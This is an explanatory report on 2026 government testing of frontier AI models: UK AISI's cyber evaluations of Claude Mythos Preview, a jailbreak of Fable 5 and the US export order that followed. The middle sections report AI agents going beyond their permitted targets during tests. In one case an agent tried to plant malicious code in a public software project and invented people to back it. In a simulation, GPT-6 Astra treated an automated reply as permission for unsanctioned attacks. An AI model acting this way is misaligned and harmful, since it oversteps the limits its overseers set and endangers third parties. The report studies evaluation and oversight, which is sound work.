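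The evidence leaders saw also depended on who briefed them. Albright describes a table in one of Joe's briefings that compared the tubes with the Beams and Zippe centrifuges but left out the Iraqi rocket, whose dimensions Joe knew. A participant told Albright that senior officials had seen the table. They were unlikely to notice the omission, but they could have asked whether Iraq had bought such tubes before and what it had done with them. The IAEA had the answers in its files. Its leaders briefed Powell on their doubts in December 2002, and he told them that the tubes were giving him a headache.

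## The UK AI Security Institute tests Claude Mythos Preview

A government that wants to test an unreleased AI model normally has to ask the developer for access, whereas American officials could test Iraq's aluminium tubes because Jordan had seized a shipment of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, has tested models this way since 2023. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

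### The institute

Britain launched AISI in the same year it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap Kyle's former department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office.

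By mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. CAISI, its American counterpart, had received less than half that amount in total since 2024. AISI also had priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The government promised it another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

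AISI recruits people who could work for the developers, and some of them have. Jade Leung, who was promoted to vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI's job adverts offer early access to several frontier models and plenty of computing power. Hiring such people does much to solve the shortage of expertise that most governments have, but it also means some examiners used to work for the companies they examine.

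AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Developers voluntarily give AISI access to models before deployment and let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

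### From single puzzles to a whole network

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In June, a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations to have the model before its release (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The testers began with capture-the-flag tasks, a standard computer security exercise in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI grades these tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) of text to process at the lower two levels and 50 million at the upper two. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level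 task before April 2025, while Mythos Preview succeeded at tasks of that level 73 per cent of the time.

A capture-the-flag task poses a single, isolated problem, whereas real cyber-attacks consist of dozens of steps on many machines, with each step depending on earlier ones. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones". It takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

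Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test gave little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI was careful not to report the failure as a weakness in that area.

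AISI also qualified the model's success. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody was defending the network, and it lacked much of the security software that companies often use. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

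### How AISI knew that the model was a real step

A score of 73 per cent means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. AISI could tell that they were not easy because it had run similar tests on earlier models since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

AISI's tasks differ from real attacks, and if they are easier, every model's score will be too high. Running the same tasks on many models also helps with this, because comparisons between models are much less distorted if the tasks favour them all about equally. AISI could therefore be more confident that Mythos Preview improved on its predecessors than that it could break into a particular bank.

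AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, quantified the comparison. Testers estimated how long a human expert would need for each hacking task, then calculated the task length at which each model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

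Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. AISI had checked that the February trend did not depend on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

To keep these results comparable, AISI gave every model a simple set of tools and no more than 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Recent models benefit most from a larger budget, so the token cap probably also understates their lead over older models. But without the cap, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a figure for them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, the longest of which would take 12. AISI could tell that the model was above the trend, but the tasks were too short to measure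 by how much.

Other testers of Mythos Preview were less impressed, and some argued that it was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the disagreement to two versions of the model sharing the same name. The early version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. A much stronger version followed in April, which Anthropic gave to the participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme.

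AISI also received a newer version of the model after its first report. In May it announced that this version had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If a government had tested the model only once, its results would have been outdated within weeks, even though no new product had appeared.

### What ten attempts can show

It is tempting to read the May result as a doubling of the success rate, from 30 per cent to 60. But ten attempts are very few. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the Wilson interval gives the range of success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

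**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With 3 successes in 10, the interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11 to 60 per cent.

| Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
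| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap heavily. Fisher's exact test compares the versions directly. If they were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it is, but these 20 attempts are weak evidence. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

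The same test gives p ≈ 0.21 for Mythos Preview's three successes against none for Opus 4.6. So April's most quotable result, that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, does not by itself establish that it was better than Opus 4.6. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3. The evidence for a real improvement comes from that average and from the many shorter tasks.

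Ten attempts were enough, however, to show that the model could complete the range, since that required only one success. For a government worried about misuse, this may be the more important finding, because an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were only 11 per cent, the bottom of the interval, five independent attempts would still have a 44 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 30 per cent, the chance would be 83 per cent. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and lead them to block the next one, but the range had no alarms, so the test could not measure how often this would happen.

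Ten failures would have been much less informative. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt has about a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten, so a government that saw no successes could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model was harmless.

All ten attempts were also on the same network. With a thousand attempts, officials would have had a very precise success rate for The Last Ones, but they would still have learned little about how well the model could attack any other company's computers.

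### What the government did with the result

In its April report, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. It referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, and to its Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers protection against common attacks. AISI measures what models can do, while the NCSC tells businesses how to respond. The NCSC also published advice on using AI models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

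This was a sensible use of an uncertain result. In 1943 Churchill's ministers could decide to bomb Peenemünde without knowing how much the German rocket weighed. Similarly, a company should install security updates whether the model's success rate is 11 per cent or 60. The advice would have been worth following even if AISI had overestimated Mythos Preview, because it also protects against human attackers.

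A decision to restrict the model would have needed better evidence about defended networks, but AISI had no power to make one.

The institute's influence on ministers grew over the year. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk that AI systems would soon develop their successors with little human involvement. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and cited it before a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

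Burnham announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and that the government would pass a bill requiring essential services to report serious cyber-attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget had already set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. AISI's influence on these measures is hard to tell, because an attack had just forced some of the work and pensions ministry's services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

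### The July runs on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI's own testing became a hazard while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' filters and left the internet connected so that the AI agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own, using software that lets it act on a computer.

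In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

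Of the ten runs, Mythos 5 was responsible for nine, out of 43 it took part in, and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35. The runs were not independent, so these figures are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than they appear to be. Most of the actions were part of one connected series, in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up.

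AISI had given the agents the internet connection, so they had not escaped from anything. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Those faults cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents did similar things in runs where they had everything they needed.

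The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It had decided that open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Its own reports that spring had shown how fast they were improving.

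AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also building real-time monitoring and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. It intends to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review the incident. The October Budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

AISI connected the tests to the internet to make them realistic, so with these precautions they may miss some of what a model could do for a real attacker. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own testing that summer, so the problem is not limited to government.

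### Reproducing the accident in a simulation

AISI then designed a test based on the accident. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it used language models to simulate an entire cyber evaluation, including the people and websites outside it, so that an agent could attack a simulated software project without touching a real one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the method. The test measured how often a model attacked targets it had not been given, whereas the Mythos Preview tests measured how well a model could attack an assigned target.

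Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval.

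AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters, which are supposed to block this behaviour. Its main reservation was that the model may have recognised the simulation, which could have made it more or less willing to attack, so the 29.2 per cent figure may not apply outside the test. AISI said only that the model might attempt the same thing in reality. It also pointed out that a test based on past accidents can find only kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

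### Access that others can withdraw

Everything AISI learned about these models depended on their developers' cooperation. After the government responded to consultation on its AI white paper, a critic told PoliticsHome that the government's approach was "reliant on the goodwill" of AI companies. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, made the same complaint after Burnham's warning, arguing in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there. Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

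Developers could cut off AISI's access, and so could the US government. In the Lords debate in June, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make its Mythos and Fable models unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A British law requiring access would have put Anthropic in an awkward position but could not have bound the American government.

Still, the arrangement has worked better than the objection suggests. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, and it received unreleased OpenAI models later in the year. Developers trusted it with versions that lacked their usual filters. AISI also reported findings about Astra that embarrassed OpenAI, rather than keeping quiet to stay on good terms with developers. But a company that has always agreed to tests may still refuse when it has most to hide. Burnham's response in November was still only to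 ask companies to be transparent and offer them AISI's help.

### Do simulated networks flatter the models?

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. AISI had built a route through it, so the model knew, or could guess, that a solution existed. A real network may have no such route, and a model that is good at solving puzzles may be less good at finding out whether a solution exists.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy". According to AISI's report of 1 December 2026, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, the network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete the range.

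GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. The newest model's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts give a Wilson interval of 76 to 100 per cent for the success rate, so a small sample can be quite informative when the result is this one-sided.

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The models had no internet access, and no security team was trying to stop them. A real attacker would also have had to get around the developer's filters and break into the network. It is therefore still reasonable to object that simulations overstate models' abilities,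 but that objection can no longer rest on the planted route.

The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and warned that attackers could compromise some British businesses' networks. It told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to stop relying on assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technologists, said the advice was not new but had become urgent.

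AISI's cautious wording in April has held up well. The institute claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack *at least* weakly defended networks, and it predicted that more capable models would follow. But its forecast for the Zero Energy range was wrong, even though it had more experience testing these models than almost any other public body. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian.

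## The US export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The UK AI Security Institute could test Anthropic's models but had no power to restrict them. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep it and a sister model from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later. Officials had issued it within about a day of hearing that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and it is still unclear how much testing informed their decision.

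### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had strong filters, and when they blocked a request, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's early estimate was that at least 95 per cent of sessions never used the older model (Fortune, 2026).

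The main events are well documented, but much of the account of what happened between them comes from anonymous sources. Times are Eastern.

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
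| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | One unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched off both models worldwide | Anthropic; press reports for the time |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets Mythos 5 return to listed organisations | Commerce letter |
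| 30 June | The department withdraws the order | Commerce letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was an odd source for a damaging report. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy raised the bypass during a call about something else, and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes another unnamed person who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, Amazon was responding to a request rather than lobbying. Unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that at least five other companies called senior officials.

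Accounts of the calls on 12 June conflict too. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that officials had then reluctantly issued the order (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). If the 90-minute deadline was real, it expired almost three hours before the letter arrived.

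The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

### Did the bypass work?

Officials and Anthropic argued about three questions as if they were one: whether the bypass worked, how much dangerous ability it released, and whether people could get the same ability from rival models.

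The government was confident that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, about the findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, acknowledged only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. By 30 June Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

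Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report at the time. Anthropic had sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report did not show a bypass, because the model had done only what defenders need it to do. She based this conclusion on the written report, not on an independent test.

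The disagreement is largely about what counts as defeating Anthropic's filters. The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which makes it less likely that a harmful one slips through. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got some of these probably harmless requests past the filters but did not obtain anything dangerous.

### How much ability did it release?

The government's claims about what the researchers had done varied. Axios's unnamed sources said the researchers had reached "portions" of the Mythos model that threatened national security. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* described a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Quartz (2026) reported that the researchers had partially bypassed the safeguards. An official who had heard that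 the full cyber abilities were accessible would have had much more reason to act quickly than one who had heard of a partial bypass.

Anthropic said that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work that did not draw on the model's most dangerous skills. Moussouris agreed, and the government has not published a test that contradicts them.

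But a better bypass might release more than the report showed. Amazon's researchers had found theirs within two days of the launch, and a foreign intelligence service could spend months looking for one. Anthropic answered that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This was reassuring but not conclusive, and Anthropic itself expected somebody to find one eventually.

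### Could rival models do the same?

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with Amazon's report could have repeated them cheaply.

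An unnamed administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That is consistent with Anthropic's result, because the official was comparing everything the underlying model could do, while Anthropic was comparing what Amazon's researchers had got out of it. To decide whether to act, a government needed to know what a determined attacker could get from Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed but not from a model already on sale, and neither side published that.

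More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they called models of the Mythos class "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories use such tools for a living, but Moussouris said the colleagues who signed with her had not read Amazon's report. Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 more highly than they did, saying it finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The British institute's spring tests gave the signatories some support, since GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, although Mythos 5 was a later model.

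### What CAISI tested

CAISI was the obvious office to settle these questions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test the safeguards before the launch and received explicit approval to release Fable 5. But another source close to the company told Axios only that officials had been notified and did not object.

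It is less clear what anyone tested between Jassy's call and the order. The NSA had less than a day to look at Amazon's findings, and "run past" could mean anything from repeating the experiment to quickly reading the findings. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official said the government had run its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether it ran them before or after the order.

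Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer makes CAISI sound central to the decision, whereas Transformer describes it as peripheral. Kessler may have been describing how the department generally divides its work, rather than saying that CAISI had recommended this order.

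CAISI played a larger part in lifting the order. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where its co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour with government specialists. The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests, and said it stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

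But attackers can keep trying, and 100 independent attempts with a 1 per cent chance each would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic argues that the few answers that get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also monitors users for signs of misuse. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The phrase is Anthropic's, and the public cannot check it against CAISI's report because, according to Transformer, the administration in June stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If Anthropic summarised CAISI fairly, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order, though they could still have wanted one gap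 closed.

Lutnick explained the end of the order in fairly general terms. In a letter of 26 June, he mentioned "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he cited the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks *now* presented" by the models (emphasis added; quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). He also wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

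Anthropic had meanwhile promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new classifier or these promises did more to end the dispute.

### Why export law fitted badly

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company in private that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. According to Bloomberg, which obtained the letter, Lutnick required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (reprinted in News Times, 2026).

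The department relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One concerns exports that might serve military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

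Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule makes sense for blueprints, because an engineer who has studied them can take the knowledge home. People who use Fable 5, however, never receive the model. They send questions to a data centre and get answers back. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had said that the mere possibility of access to a technology did not count as releasing it. Giving someone the model's weights would be much easier to call an export.

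The government's best reply is that access can leak some of the technology through *distillation*, in which someone puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the same regulations exempt finished software from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

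Even if the order was lawful, nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off a French hospital's security team while leaving the bypass available to American criminals. The order stopped misuse only because Anthropic could not block foreign users alone. Lutnick apparently understood this. According to the unnamed US official, when Amodei called to say that the letter would force him to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

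The department had a practical reason to use export law anyway, because Congress had not given any agency the power to recall an unsafe model. An "is informed" letter was quick, and Kessler said it did not need the review by other departments that a licence application goes through. President Trump's executive order of 2 June only asked developers to share new models with the government voluntarily. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the export order, and the department withdrew it a week later.

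### The delay of GPT-5.6

A few weeks later, the same worries arose about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its general release. Citing an unnamed source, Axios reported on 3 July that the model was on hold and that OpenAI was discussing its release with officials every day. CEPA, a think tank, wrote that OpenAI had limited the release of its most advanced model because of the White House's concerns about hacking. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board, describes a "government-mandated preview" followed by wider release in July. None of these accounts mentions a formal order, and Transformer says CAISI was peripheral to this decision as well.

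The delay is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general and not only about Anthropic. It fits what the unnamed official told Axios in June, that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. But critics had just accused officials of singling out one company, which also gave those officials a reason to treat the next company similarly.

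OpenAI had an easier choice than Anthropic. It could postpone a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had also seen what happened when Anthropic argued. The government's process was less voluntary than it sounded. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

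### A justified precaution?

Anthropic had spent two months saying that models of this kind were too dangerous for general release, then released one and relied on filters to make it safe. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users could easily get past those filters, Fable 5 might pose a risk large enough to justify intervention in any other technology. On 12 June officials had a report from a respected company that the filters had failed. They could not know how badly, but they could later reverse a shutdown, which they could not do with an attack on a bank.

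This argument is strongest for the first few days. A temporary shutdown gives time for tests, but comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on the reported flaws should not have taken eighteen days. The shutdown had a significant downside because it also cut off Mythos 5, which defenders were using to find and repair flaws in important software.

The bypass does not easily explain why the order included Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations it trusted. It was also the first to return, to a list of approved organisations. If officials had mainly feared what the models would do without filters, Mythos 5 would probably have come back last.

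The order makes more sense if officials were worried about who had access. Several outlets reported this explanation from unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's side says it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order. Lutnick also mentioned foreign military intelligence in his letter. On this view, Amazon's report only triggered a decision that the security agencies already wanted. The order could still have been a reasonable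 precaution, but against a different danger from the one the public heard about.

### Or a decision led by access and rivalry?

Critics first object to how the warning reached the government. Jassy could reach Treasury Secretary Bessent on the day he raised the problem, although Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Anthropic also had poor relations with the administration. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some controls on frontier models may be warranted, questioned whether national security was the real motive for the order.

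Comments from officials gave the critics some support. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Another suggested that the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix". A company's attitude can be relevant to safety, since a company that dismisses warnings may miss the next one, but it does not make a bypass more dangerous.

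The claim of commercial rivalry is the weaker half of this case. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it would also lose money if Anthropic failed. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was worried about every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials and might have had clearer motives, but their names are not public.

Both explanations predict most of what happened, including a hurried letter and a long negotiation, but a dated technical assessment could show which is more likely. If the NSA or CAISI had reproduced the bypass before 5.21 p.m. on 12 June and found that it released much more than Anthropic admits, the order would look like a sound precaution. If officials had only CAISI's favourable assessment, the order would look much more like a response to influential callers. It would also help to know whether officials had tried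 the same test on rival models and, if so, why those models stayed on sale. The companies' messages to officials would show whether any competitor had asked for the shutdown.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of this on 18 June. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the offices that prepared them, and the results of any tests on other models. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They gave him until 26 June to answer and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting.

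## The US testing office and the classified benchmark

CAISI seems to have had little influence on the order that took Fable 5 offline. The office is small, has no power over developers and had three heads in 2026. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA, the electronic spying agency, the leading role in judging frontier models and ordered a classified benchmark for the purpose.

### Three names in three years

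The office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, following an executive order by President Biden. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out other leading developers.

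Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the office stayed open. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The administration gave it more work in July in its AI Action Plan.

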